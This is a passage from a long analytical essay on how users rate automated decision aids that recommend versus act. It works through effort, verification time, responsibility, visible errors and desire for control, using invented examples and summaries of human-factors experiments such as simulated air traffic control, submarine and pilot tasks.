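If the system never errs, the acting aid is twice as useful. The two are equal when *e* is 0.125, or one error in eight tasks, and above that the recommending aid is better. These figures are invented, but a higher error rate would favour the recommending aid with other figures too, because checking a recommendation always takes time but helps only when there is an error to catch. An experiment without errors measures the time spent checking but none of the benefit, so it is biased in favour of the weak claim.

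Perfect recommendations also look better than they should when compared with an aid that only shows reliable information. The lack of errors therefore does not favour the strong claim in the same way, and it cannot be the reason if users still rate the recommendations lower.

An automated aid that makes mistakes can seem flawless to participants who rate it early. If an aid gets 1 in 100 tasks wrong and its errors are independent, about 82% of participants (0.99²⁰) would see no errors in the first 20 tasks, and 13% would still have seen none after 200.

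Experimenters can plan a failure so that every participant sees one, but this overstates how often the aid fails. One failure in 20 tasks is a 5% rate, five times the true rate in this example, and participants who have just dealt with the failure may give it still more weight. Asking for ratings both before and after the failure would at least show how much of the acting aid's advantage depended on participants not having seen it fail.

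## The work a recommendation saves and the work it adds

A recommendation may get a low rating because it saves the user little effort. An aid that proposes a turn still leaves the air traffic controller to look at the traffic, judge whether the turn is safe and radio the pilot. On this explanation, users are neither confused nor prejudiced against machines. They rate the aid low because it does little for them. The argument has four premises:

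- Users rate an aid by how much effort it saves them.
- A recommendation leaves the user to check the proposal and carry it out.
- Checking a proposal can take nearly as much effort as deciding without one.
- A system that acts removes most of this work.

Together these imply the weak claim but not the strong one, which is true only if a recommendation also saves less effort than an informational aid. That depends on how long each part of the work takes.

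### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a decision takes 30 seconds without an aid: 20 to assess the situation, 5 to choose an action and 5 to carry it out. A better display halves the assessment time. With a recommending aid, the user spends 3 seconds reading the proposal, 18 verifying it and 5 carrying it out. With an acting system, the user spends 3 seconds reading a report of what the system has done and verifies one action in four, so verification takes an average of 4.5 seconds per action.

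| Arrangement | Reading | Assessing or verifying | Choosing | Acting | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| Better display | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Recommendation, always verified | 3 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
| Acting system, verified a quarter of the time | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Recommendation, never verified | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 22 |

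If ratings follow the time saved, a user who verifies every recommendation will rate the recommending aid below both the display and the acting system, as in the strong claim. The last row describes the same aid with a user who accepts every recommendation without checking it against the evidence. The time saved rises from 4 seconds to 22, almost as many as with the acting system, and the dip disappears.

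The example leaves out errors, so it doesn't show that a user who skips verification also carries out every wrong proposal.

### Which assumptions create the dip

Let *v* be the share of recommendations that the user verifies, and *w* the share of the acting system's actions. The recommending aid then saves 22 − 18*v* seconds per decision, and the acting system saves 27 − 18*w*. The acting system's advantage is the difference between them:

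5 + 18(*v* − *w*) seconds.

In the example, the acting system's advantage over the recommending one is 18.5 seconds. Five of those seconds are the time it takes to carry out an action. The other 13.5 are saved only if the user checks the acting system less often than the recommending one. So it is misleading to say that a system that acts removes most of the work. It removes the last step, and the user removes most of the rest by checking less often, which they could also have done with the recommendations.

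Users may have good reasons to check a recommended action differently from one the system has already taken. They can hardly avoid thinking about an action they have to carry out themselves, whereas a completed action requires nothing from them. But this is a claim about users' habits, and the effort argument needs evidence for it.

The weak claim holds even if the user verifies both aids equally often, because the acting system saves 5 seconds more. The strong claim, that the recommending aid saves less than the display, holds only if 22 − 18*v* is less than 10, which means the user must verify more than two thirds of the recommendations.

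The recommending aid in the example also lacks the better display. If the designer added that display, and verification took 9 seconds instead of 18, a decision would take 3 + 9 + 5 = 17 seconds. Even a user who verified everything would save 13 seconds, more than the 10 saved by the display alone. Much of the dip in the example therefore comes from comparing a good display with a recommendation on a poor one.

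With equal displays, a dip can still occur if the user doesn't let the recommendation replace any thinking. Suppose she first assesses the situation and chooses an action, which takes 15 seconds with the better display, and then reads the proposal to see whether it matches her choice. Reading it adds 3 seconds, so she needs 15 + 3 + 5 = 23 seconds, compared with 20 if the aid had made no recommendation. On the old display she needs 33 seconds, which is longer than with no aid at all. She would avoid the extra 3 seconds if she could ignore the proposal without reading it.

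### How long checking takes

Checking a recommendation can take nearly as much work as deciding without one, depending on which part of the decision is hard. To check that a recommended turn is safe, a controller has to know where the other aircraft are heading, and she would need to know that to choose a turn herself. The recommendation saves her only the work of choosing, which took 5 of the 30 seconds in the example.

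If the proportions are reversed, assessment takes 5 seconds and the choice takes 20. This could describe a scheduler who can see all the constraints at a glance but has to try many arrangements before one fits. If verification again takes nine tenths as long as assessment, the task takes 3 + 4.5 + 5 = 12.5 seconds with the recommending aid, a saving of 17.5. The better display saves only 2.5 seconds, because there was little assessment to speed up. The recommendation level is now well between the other two.

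The benefit also depends on how thoroughly the user checks the recommendation. A scheduler may need only a few seconds to confirm that a proposed schedule breaks no rules, but confirming that it is the best one available requires comparing it with the alternatives, which is most of the work of the original decision. Two people with the same aid could therefore honestly report very different benefits.

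Evaluators sometimes assume how much time automation saves instead of measuring it. *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT*, which concerns the review of treatment plans in external beam radiotherapy, estimates time savings by giving each check a weight for the manual work that remains. The weight is 1 with no automation, 0.5 with partial automation and 0 with full automation. These weights may be a reasonable first estimate for planning, but they fix the saving from partial automation at half. An evaluation that uses them cannot show that a partially automated check takes almost as long as a manual one, or that people keep watching a fully automated one.

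### When a person and a computer both produce options

The best evidence that a computer's proposals can add work comes from Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards a deadline at the centre of a display. They received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for boxes that reached the deadline. They got no credit for a half-finished elimination and could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy for choosing which ones to tackle.

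Ten levels of automation divided four functions between the student and the computer: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Only five of the levels are needed to understand the main result, and at all five the student and the computer shared the monitoring.

| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Person | Person | Both |
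| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |

Students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they thought up the strategy alone and the computer helped to carry it out. They dealt with fewer when both they and the computer generated options. Batch processing and decision support are especially useful to compare because they differ only in whether the computer adds options to the person's own. If students could have ignored the added options without effort, the options should have done no harm. Endsley and Kaber report that performance was also significantly worse when the person and the computer both generated options than when the computer did so alone, so poor computer strategies are not an obvious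 explanation.

Kaber and Endsley suggest that having to generate options may have overloaded the students. But students also generated the options under action support and batch processing, where they did best, so this can't be the whole explanation. More plausibly, the extra load came from having to read and compare the computer's options while still generating their own. Similarly, a controller who decides for herself and then reads the proposal takes longer than she would with no proposal.

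In the same experiment, however, fewer boxes reached the deadline as automation increased. The number was lowest under the rigid system and automated decision making, and the latter used joint generation. Boxes could also collide, so a student who eliminated fewer of them did not necessarily let more reach the deadline. Joint generation apparently slowed people down without making them overlook more, and whether that is worse depends on how much speed matters relative to completeness.

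None of these levels is exactly the recommendation level, because the computer carried out at least part of the action at each of them. In the experiment, automating implementation improved performance more than automating any other function as long as the system worked, but people recovered less well from failures. A recommending aid leaves implementation to the user. In a task that consists mostly of simple actions, the 5 seconds in the worked example would be a much larger share of the total, so the weak claim would be easier to satisfy.

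### Effects on the rest of the job

People usually have other tasks to do while they use a decision aid, and their performance on those tasks can show how much attention the aid takes. Tatasciore and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, with a simulated submarine. Participants tracked the location and heading of contacts, the vessels a submarine has detected. They had to classify each contact, mark the point where it would come closest to the submarine, and dive when necessary. One group had no automation, another got recommendations on how to classify contacts, and a third had a system that classified them itself.

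Compared with no automation, recommendations improved performance on the aided task and lowered workload, but they made participants worse at the tasks the aid did not cover. The system that acted on its own performed its task perfectly until it failed. It also lowered workload, and it did not harm participants' situation awareness or their performance on the unaided tasks.

The effort argument would lead us to expect this pattern, with one complication. If recommendations merely saved less time than a system that acts, participants should still have had a little more time for their other tasks than with no aid, but they did worse at those tasks. Perhaps reading and checking the recommendations took longer than deciding unaided, or the recommendations may have led participants to classify contacts they would otherwise have left. For example, a person who made 10 decisions unaided at 30 seconds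 each would spend 300 seconds on them. If an aid cut each decision to 26 seconds but prompted her to make 15, she would spend 390 seconds and have 90 seconds less for the rest of her job, even though each decision was easier.

The second possibility fits the lower workload better, because people may judge workload by how hard each decision feels rather than by the total time spent deciding. It is also less damaging for recommendations, since the extra decisions may have been worth making. An experimenter would have to count and time the decisions to tell the two possibilities apart.

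Participants probably did not do worse on the other tasks because automation made them inattentive. A system that acts instead of recommending gives people even less to do, so it should have made them at least as inattentive, yet their performance on the other tasks did not drop when they used one.

Late in the experiment the automation failed, by recommending a wrong classification or by carrying one out. Participants whose system carried out classifications itself were less likely to detect the failure than those whose system only recommended them. Just after the failure, they also classified less accurately than participants who had worked without automation throughout. When they returned to working manually, however, they did no worse than that group, so they seem to have been unprepared for the failure but to have kept the skill.

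The difference in detection supports the example's main assumption, that people check a system's actions less often than its recommendations. It also means that some of the time an acting system saves is time the user should have spent checking. Tatasciore and colleagues did not compare users' ratings of benefit, so their evidence concerns the mechanism behind the weak claim, not the claim itself.

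### Pilots who fired the weapon themselves

A flight simulation gave a less clear result. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested 12 pilots with just under 100 to 5,500 hours of flying experience. The pilots had three tasks at once: keeping the aircraft on a path drawn on the display, correcting any of five lights and four gauges that showed an abnormal state, and searching the ground for targets. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and the pilot had to fire the weapon that matched its shape.

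Only the targeting task had automation. Under full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and fired. Under partial automation, it found and identified the target and selected the weapon, but the pilot had to confirm that these were right and release the weapon. Partial automation was on the border between the recommendation level and management by consent, because a single response both approved the proposal and carried it out. Every pilot used both versions, and Hancock balanced the order in which they used them.

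When a light or gauge went wrong, pilots responded in 3.28 seconds on average under partial automation and 3.81 seconds under full automation. They were quicker at this unaided task when the computer did less for them, the reverse of the submarine result. But they followed the flight path more accurately under full automation. Both kinds of automation improved their flying compared with doing everything by hand, but neither significantly changed their response times.

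The evidence for a difference between partial and full automation is weak. With 12 people, the *t* statistic in a paired comparison must exceed 2.20 to be significant at the 5% level. Hancock's were 2.28 for the lights and gauges and 2.25 for flying. For the lights and gauges, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in response time is roughly 0.02 to 1.04 seconds, so the true difference might be negligible or about twice what he found.

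Hancock attributes the difference, if it is real, to how pilots moved their eyes. The flight path and the targets were in the middle of the display, and the lights and gauges were at the upper left. Under partial automation, no weapon fired without the pilot's consent, so a pilot could look away from the middle and return when ready. Under full automation, the system might fire at any moment, so pilots who wanted to check that it had fired correctly had to keep watching the middle. This would explain why they flew better and noticed the lights later under full automation.

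The pilots had a particular reason to watch. Hancock told them that after the fully automated trial he would ask how many targets the system had correctly destroyed, and he reminded them of this before it began. He did this to keep them from neglecting the automated task. As a result, they had to check every action under full automation. In the terms of the worked example, *w* rose to 1, and the acting system's advantage shrank to the time it takes to carry out the action, which is only a moment for a pilot releasing a weapon.

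Other features of the simulation meant that the partial version took little effort to use. A pilot can tell a cube from a pyramid at a glance, so verification took far less than 18 seconds, and only one target appeared per minute. The computer also found the targets, which spared pilots a visual search that would have competed with flying. That benefit has more to do with acquiring information than with recommending an action.

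The submarine and flight results are therefore compatible. A recommendation draws attention from other tasks when it is hard to check, as does a system that acts on its own when the user has to watch it closely. Designers can influence how much checking or watching is needed. An aid that waits for the user also lets the user choose when to check, a benefit not reflected in the total time spent checking. This benefit shrinks when the decision is urgent, since a controller with two converging aircraft can't put off reading the proposal for long.

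Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. His results show that this need not slow the response to other events, but performance alone is not enough to decide the question. He acknowledges that it is hard to weigh tracking error against a fraction of a second.

### Whether ratings follow effort

Even if we knew how much effort each aid saved, users might not rate the aids accordingly, because they might not notice the saving. Hancock asked his pilots about time load, mental effort and stress after every trial, and found no significant differences between manual control, partial automation and full automation, even though the manual trials plainly required more of the pilots and their flying suffered. He suggests that trial length may have hidden a difference. The automated trials lasted six minutes and the manual ones four, so two more minutes of flying could have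 offset the help with targets. Experienced pilots may also have had capacity to spare in every condition.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), found something similar. In it, 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task with one of two aids. One aid highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student worked out which pairs would come too close. The other resolved conflicts by itself. Each missed 6 of the 30 conflicts. Every three minutes, students rated their workload and trust in the automation.

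Students trusted the acting aid more, by 0.95 standard deviations. Their workload was only about 0.25 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The aid handled 24 conflicts for them in 90 minutes, or one every 3.75 minutes. They still had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them off, and look for conflicts the aid had missed. An aid may save a lot of work on a single decision, as in the worked example, but save little across a whole shift if such decisions are rare.

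This experiment had no recommendation level, but it gives a reason not to treat users' trust in an aid as a measure of the effort it saved. The highlighting aid also marked pairs that only came close to a conflict, and some students may have seen these as mistakes even though they knew what the highlighting meant. If so, their lower trust would have had little to do with effort.

"Effort saved" can also mean either that the work felt easier or that more got done, and these don't always increase together. Endsley and Kaber found that people reported less workload when the computer selected the option, but their performance improved only slightly. It improved most when the computer implemented the option. A user who rates an aid by how hard the work felt would therefore value having the computer choose, while one who rates it by how much she got done would value having it carry out the choice.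 A recommending aid does part of the choosing and none of the carrying out, so both users might rate it below a system that acts, though not necessarily below a better display.

Users may also give more weight to some moments than to others. To explain his pilots' workload ratings, Hancock cites research on painful and pleasant experiences, which found that people's later judgements depended more on the most intense moments than on the total. If ratings of aids work in the same way, adding up the seconds saved and lost will not predict them. A controller might save 4 seconds on each of 19 quiet decisions, then lose 3 seconds, with several aircraft calling at once, reading a proposal she has no time to verify. She may mostly remember those 3 seconds, even though the aid saved her 73 over the session.

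## Control, responsibility and errors the user can see

Even if checking a recommendation took no effort, the air traffic controller might still rate the aid low for other reasons. If she would have chosen the same turn herself, the aid added nothing to her decision. If the turn goes wrong, she is the one who radioed it to the pilot. She also reads every proposal before it is carried out, so she sees mistakes she might miss if the system acted on its own. In several experiments, however, people often liked to keep control and would give up speed or accuracy for it, which suggests they might rate a recommending aid higher.

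### Credit for advice the user did not need

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how people's trust in an aid changes after each piece of advice. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes on an unrelated memory task. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw two pictures and had to pick the one they had seen before. They first chose from memory, then saw the aid's recommendation, then made a final choice and learned whether it was right. After every trial they rated their trust in the aid on a line, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the participant.

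Because participants answered before they saw the recommendation, the researchers could tell whether they had needed it.

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

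Participants almost never abandoned an answer that the aid agreed with, so the table omits those two combinations.

A correct recommendation raised trust more when it corrected a participant's mistake than when it confirmed an answer the participant already had right. The difference is only 0.7 points, but it affects how accurate an aid must be to maintain trust. If right advice adds *r* points and wrong advice subtracts *w*, trust stays level when the aid is right in *w*/(*r* + *w*) of cases. For a participant who starts with the wrong answer and accepts the aid's choice, that is 4.2/(1.9 + 4.2), or 69%. For one who starts with the right answer and keeps it, it is 3.7/(1.2 + 3.7), or 76%. The calculation is rough, since gains must shrink as trust nears 100, but it suggests that an aid must be more accurate to keep the trust of people who already have the right answer.

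Yang and colleagues treat the smaller credit as a bias. It may be one if trust is supposed to reflect the aid's accuracy, which does not depend on whether the user knew the answer. In a rating of benefit, however, the smaller credit is fair, apart from any reassurance the aid provided, because a recommendation that confirms a correct decision does not change the result.

Wrong advice lowered trust by about three times as much as right advice raised it. A user who estimated the aid's accuracy from its past record would react in a similar way. If the user estimates from *n* earlier cases that the aid is right with probability *m*, one more success raises the estimate by (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1), and one more failure lowers it by *m*/(*n* + 1). A failure therefore changes the estimate *m*/(1 − *m*) times as much as a success, which is three times as much if *m* is 0.75. Average trust at the end of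 the experiment ranged from 57 with the least reliable aid to 82 with the most reliable, so if we can read those ratings as estimates of accuracy, the asymmetry is roughly what the evidence warranted.

The way users assign credit could make the weak claim true if they compare a recommendation with what they would have done but rarely do so for a system that acts. The controller would then credit the acting system with every conflict it resolves, but credit the recommending aid only with the conflicts she would have got wrong. However, nobody in this experiment used an acting system, and many recommending aids don't ask for the user's answer first. If credit does affect ratings, skilled users should rate recommendations lower than novices do.

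What users expect the aid to do for them also matters. *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* reports an experiment in which 35 students matched rotated images over 60 trials, choosing from five options in each. The task was based on a scenario in which a pharmacist fills a bottle and a computer checks the pills. Trust fell most when the aid endorsed a wrong answer, and next most when it contradicted a right one. In the picture experiment, wrong advice after a wrong answer also endorsed that answer, but it lowered trust by 4.2 points, less than wrong advice did after a right answer. A pharmacist relies on the computer to catch her mistakes, so she has a particular reason to resent it when it endorses one.

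### Answering for a decision while contributing less

Kandul et al. (2023) argue that human control has two main purposes, to prevent mistakes and to determine who is responsible for those that happen. In their experiment, people predicted whether a simulated spaceship would land successfully, and their predictions were less accurate when the pilot was an AI than when it was a human. Someone who cannot tell when a system will fail will struggle to prevent its mistakes, but can still take the blame for them. On this explanation, users rate recommendations low because the aid makes most of the decision but leaves them with all of the responsibility.

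To test this, we need to know how much the person contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure based on information theory and applied it to autonomous weapons. For a user who takes an action *X* after seeing an aid's output *Y*, it is

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the user's actions, a measure of how uncertain an observer is about what the user will do. For two possible actions with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the aid's output. Responsibility is 0 if the observer can predict the user's action with certainty from the output, and 1 if the output doesn't help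 predict it at all.

Suppose a factory inspector rejects half of all items, the aid flags half, and the inspector follows the aid 90% of the time, whichever output it gives. Knowing the aid's output reduces the uncertainty about his decision from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so his responsibility is 47%. If he follows the aid 99% of the time, his responsibility falls to 8%, even though he still signs off on every item.

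The measure captures only what the person adds beyond the aid's output, so it can't be used to decide who deserves blame. An inspector who never looks at the aid makes every decision himself, yet his responsibility can come out at 68%. This happens if he and the aid are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, because they then agree on 82% of items simply by both being right so often. An inspector who tossed a coin would score 100%.

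In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared this measure with how responsible people felt. Sixty students inspected simulated factory items by judging whether a rectangle came from a shorter, intact group or a longer, defective one. Each student used two aids, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly, with a green or red light showing the aid's classification. The researchers varied how much the two groups of rectangles overlapped, so that half the students could do the task alone about as well as the more accurate aid, and the other half only about as well as the less accurate one.

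The table gives the responsibility that an ideal user would have taken, the responsibility calculated from what students did, and their own ratings from 1 to 7.

| Student | Aid | Ideal | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

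Students contributed less when the aid was better, and they felt less responsible. Average measured and felt responsibility correlated at 0.94 across the six conditions in this experiment and a second one. Individual ratings, however, depended more on how good a student thought the aid was than on how much that student had contributed. The less accurate students with the accurate aid departed furthest from the ideal. They overestimated their own ability, contributed nearly four times as much as they should have, and would have done better by simply obeying the light.

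In the second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two accurate aids. One aid was balanced. The other was cautious and flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones, so only about half of its warnings were right. Measured responsibility was 85% with the cautious aid and 43% with the balanced one, and felt responsibility was 4.2 and 2.3 respectively. Designers can apparently return responsibility to users by making an aid overcautious, but the students also rated the cautious aid's ability much lower, at 3.6 compared with 5.9 for the balanced one.

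The questionnaire can't show that people dislike an aid that leaves them responsible. Its items on felt responsibility covered how much the student had used the aid and whether the aid had contributed little, so that "I could have similar performance without it." Agreeing with that statement is close to giving the aid a low benefit rating, so felt responsibility and rated benefit move in opposite directions partly because of the wording.

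Students were also asked whether a person using the aid "remains responsible" for the classification. The less accurate students' answers averaged 5.9 for the less accurate aid and 4.3 for the accurate one, a fall of 1.6, while their felt contribution fell by 1.8. The accurate students' answers to the two questions fell by 0.9 and 1.0. So when students thought a person contributed less, they seem to have held that person less responsible by about the same amount. This is evidence against the responsibility explanation, at least in a laboratory where a mistake loses a point or two. An employer or an accident investigator may hold the person more responsible than the students did.

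*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) examines something closer to the situation of someone who must act without really deciding. In the experiment, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone and chose how to rescue it from ten critical situations, such as a low battery or strong wind. The screen always listed six actions, but only one, two, four or all six were available, and the system greyed out any others. In each of the first nine situations, one action saved the drone, and the system never greyed it out.

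People with a single available action made the fastest and most accurate decisions, and found the task less demanding than people with four or six. But they felt less autonomous than everyone else and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options. The gap in autonomy grew with experience. On a seven-point scale, the researchers' statistical model estimates felt autonomy after the first decision at about 4.3 with one option and 4.8 with six, and after the ninth at about 4.2 and 5.1.

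One of the two autonomy questions was directly about whether the available actions were restrictive, so some difference was almost inevitable. The effect on meaningfulness is more informative, because it suggests that people object to carrying out an action they had no part in choosing, even when the action is always right and the work is easy. Faas and colleagues also describe a study by Strich and colleagues in which loan officers entered applicants' details into an AI system and passed on its decisions. Some officers began to manipulate the details to influence the result.

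A recommendation that the user can reject differs from the single button in the drone experiment, but less so when she has no time to evaluate it or fears having to explain why she went against the computer. The experiment had no version in which the drone acted by itself, so it does not show whether people would have preferred that to pressing the only button.

### Errors that appear before they matter

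A recommending aid shows each error to the user as a proposal, before it can do harm. A system that acts may make the same error without the user noticing until the effects appear, if they ever do. The recommending aid could then seem less reliable even when both have the same error rate. This remains a hypothesis, because none of the experiments described so far gave users the same errors at both levels and varied only whether the errors were visible.

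The nearest evidence concerns forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became especially reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it perform, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In a later paper, the same researchers report that most participants had chosen the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. This is consistent with people's wide everyday reliance on algorithmic advice, from spell-checkers to Netflix (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019, *Algorithm appreciation*). The reluctance seems to come more from seeing errors than from any general dislike of computers.

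The trust ratings in the picture experiment complicate the hypothesis. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points when participants resisted it and by 5.0 when it led them to the wrong answer. A recommending aid would show users more errors, but each would lower trust by less. If we apply these figures to both kinds of aid and assume that users catch every wrong recommendation, the acting system loses less trust as long as users notice fewer than 74% of its errors (3.7/5.0). But these figures come from a memory test, where an error means one wrong answer. If an acting system brought two aircraft too close together, that single error could lower trust more than twenty bad recommendations would.

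Users can also mistake an aid's correct decisions for errors. Suppose the controller is right in 80% of decisions between two options, the aid is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 decisions, and the aid will be right in 18 of those. If the controller gets no feedback and trusts her own judgement, she will think the aid made 26 errors when it made 10. A system that acts for her seldom prompts her to work out her own answer, so it gives her fewer chances to make this mistake.

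The students in Griffiths and colleagues' study, who trusted an acting aid more than one that highlighted aircraft, may have reasoned this way, but the highlighting aid made no recommendations. A direct test could give some users of an acting system a running list of its errors. If the visibility of errors explains the weak claim, these users should rate the system lower, closer to the recommending aid.

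### People who want to keep control

People often choose control even when they lose something by it, which counts against all three explanations. In Roy and colleagues' *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, 750 people recruited online did a game-like task. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) explain in their textbook chapter *Automation* that the task used a simulated crane, and that people had to choose whether to keep using the automation or continue by hand. The experiment examined the automation's accuracy and how easily people could correct its results.

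People strongly preferred manual control, even with very poor controls, although it was much slower. When the controls were good, satisfaction stayed constant even with very inaccurate automation. If people judged aids only by the time they saved, neither result should have occurred. However, the experiment did not include an aid that makes recommendations, and people may enjoy operating a crane in a game more than a controller enjoys resolving one conflict after another.

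Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested how much control people need. In the first of three studies, 288 participants used nine facts about each of 20 high school students to forecast how the students had ranked on a maths test, earning up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20. A fourth group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

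People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. In the second study, the size of the change they could make mattered surprisingly little. In the third, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. Satisfaction with the process is close to rated benefit. This result is the best evidence here against the weak claim, because the forecasts came from the same model whether or not people could change them.

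The first study offers limited evidence about busy users, because giving up control saved its participants no work. Those who chose the unchangeable model still had to enter their own forecasts, even though these did not count. By contrast, a controller who keeps control of a conflict takes on work she could have avoided by handing it over.

The preference is also weaker in a similar experiment that Sele and Chugunova describe in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. They asked 292 students at the Swiss university ETH to predict other people's maths scores with help from either a statistical model or a human adviser. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and students knew both were equally accurate on average. When students could not adjust the estimate, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could, they chose it 7 percentage points more often and were more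 confident in their predictions.

Control made students feel better about their decisions in this experiment, but their confidence was misplaced because their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and they changed them by less when they did. The 7 points measure a shift from a human adviser to an algorithm, so they do not show how much students would have given up to keep control. They do show that most students were willing to delegate the whole decision to an algorithm.

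Users also feel a stronger sense of agency with less automation. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, had 43 students play a game in which a computer inflated a balloon. Students earned more with every pump but lost everything if the balloon burst. The game had four versions, which differed in how the inflation began. After each of 120 balloons, students rated how much control they had felt from 1 to 7.

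| Automation | How inflation began | Felt control |
|---|---|---|
| None | The student chose the key and the moment | 5.12 |
| Low | The computer specified the key and the student chose the moment | 4.58 |
| Medium | The computer specified the key and gave the student two seconds to press it | 4.10 |
| High | The computer started by itself | 3.77 |

Each decrease in felt control was statistically significant, and there was no dip in the middle. If users rated aids by how much control they felt, they would prefer recommendations to a system that acts. But all four versions let the student stop the inflation at any time, which was the only decision that affected the money. The students noticed losing control of something trivial, which shows that the feeling of control is sensitive and may be only loosely tied to benefit.

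Automation can also raise the sense of agency. In another of Chen and Zhang's experiments, 51 students played with a system that sometimes warned them before a balloon reached its limit. Felt control rose from 3.46 when a warning came on 20% of balloons to 3.91 when it came on 80%. The warnings took no control away from the students and made the outcome easier to predict. A recommendation could likewise make the controller feel more in control if it helps her predict what will happen, and less in control if she cannot understand it.

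### When control raises the rating and when it becomes a burden

Control helps users most when they can tell good proposals from bad ones. If an aid gets 10 of 100 decisions wrong, a user who corrects 6 of these errors but spoils 2 of the 90 good proposals ends up with 6 errors instead of 10. A user who corrects 2 and spoils 9 ends up with 17, and a system that acted without her would have done better. A scheduler who knows that a colleague is ill, when the computer does not, is probably like the first user. The students who left the largest errors uncorrected were closer to the second user.

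Their greater confidence suggests that ratings may not reflect this difference until people learn the results. Before then, the freedom to change a proposal should raise the rating of a recommending aid, provided the change takes little work. Having some freedom seems to matter more than how much. Two actions were enough to restore most of the drone operators' sense of autonomy, and small adjustments were enough for the forecasters. This favours management by consent, which had the highest acceptance in Halvachi and colleagues' simulated home.

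Giving the user control should lower the rating when the user has to answer for the result but lacks the time or knowledge to judge the proposal. A controller with fourteen other aircraft on her screen may have authority over the recommended turn but no practical way to use it. She gets the blame if she accepts a bad turn, and perhaps more if she rejects a good one. Blame can hardly explain the low trust in suggestions in the simulated home, where nobody had to answer for a lamp left on. Credit explains that result better, because people already knew how to turn off a lamp.

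An experimenter could test for the burden by telling half the users that they will have to justify every bad outcome to a supervisor, and having both halves rate an aid that recommends actions and one that takes them. If having to answer for outcomes lowers the ratings of recommendations, the gap between the two aids' ratings should be wider among users who expect to justify themselves, and widest among those who also know too little to check the advice.

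## Following advice too much or too little

Experiments give little evidence that people are cautious with aids they think little of, or that they make good use of aids they think highly of. If people did both, ratings would be a useful safeguard. People have followed poor aids that they distrusted and done worse as a result, and they have made too little use of aids that performed better than they did. Most of these experiments measured trust, not rated benefit, so they bear on the weak and strong claims only indirectly.

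### Trust weighed against self-confidence

The human factors researchers Lee and Moray proposed that people let an automated system do a job when they trust it more than their own ability, and do the job by hand when their self-confidence is higher. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could use automatic controllers or take over themselves. In one of them, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers.

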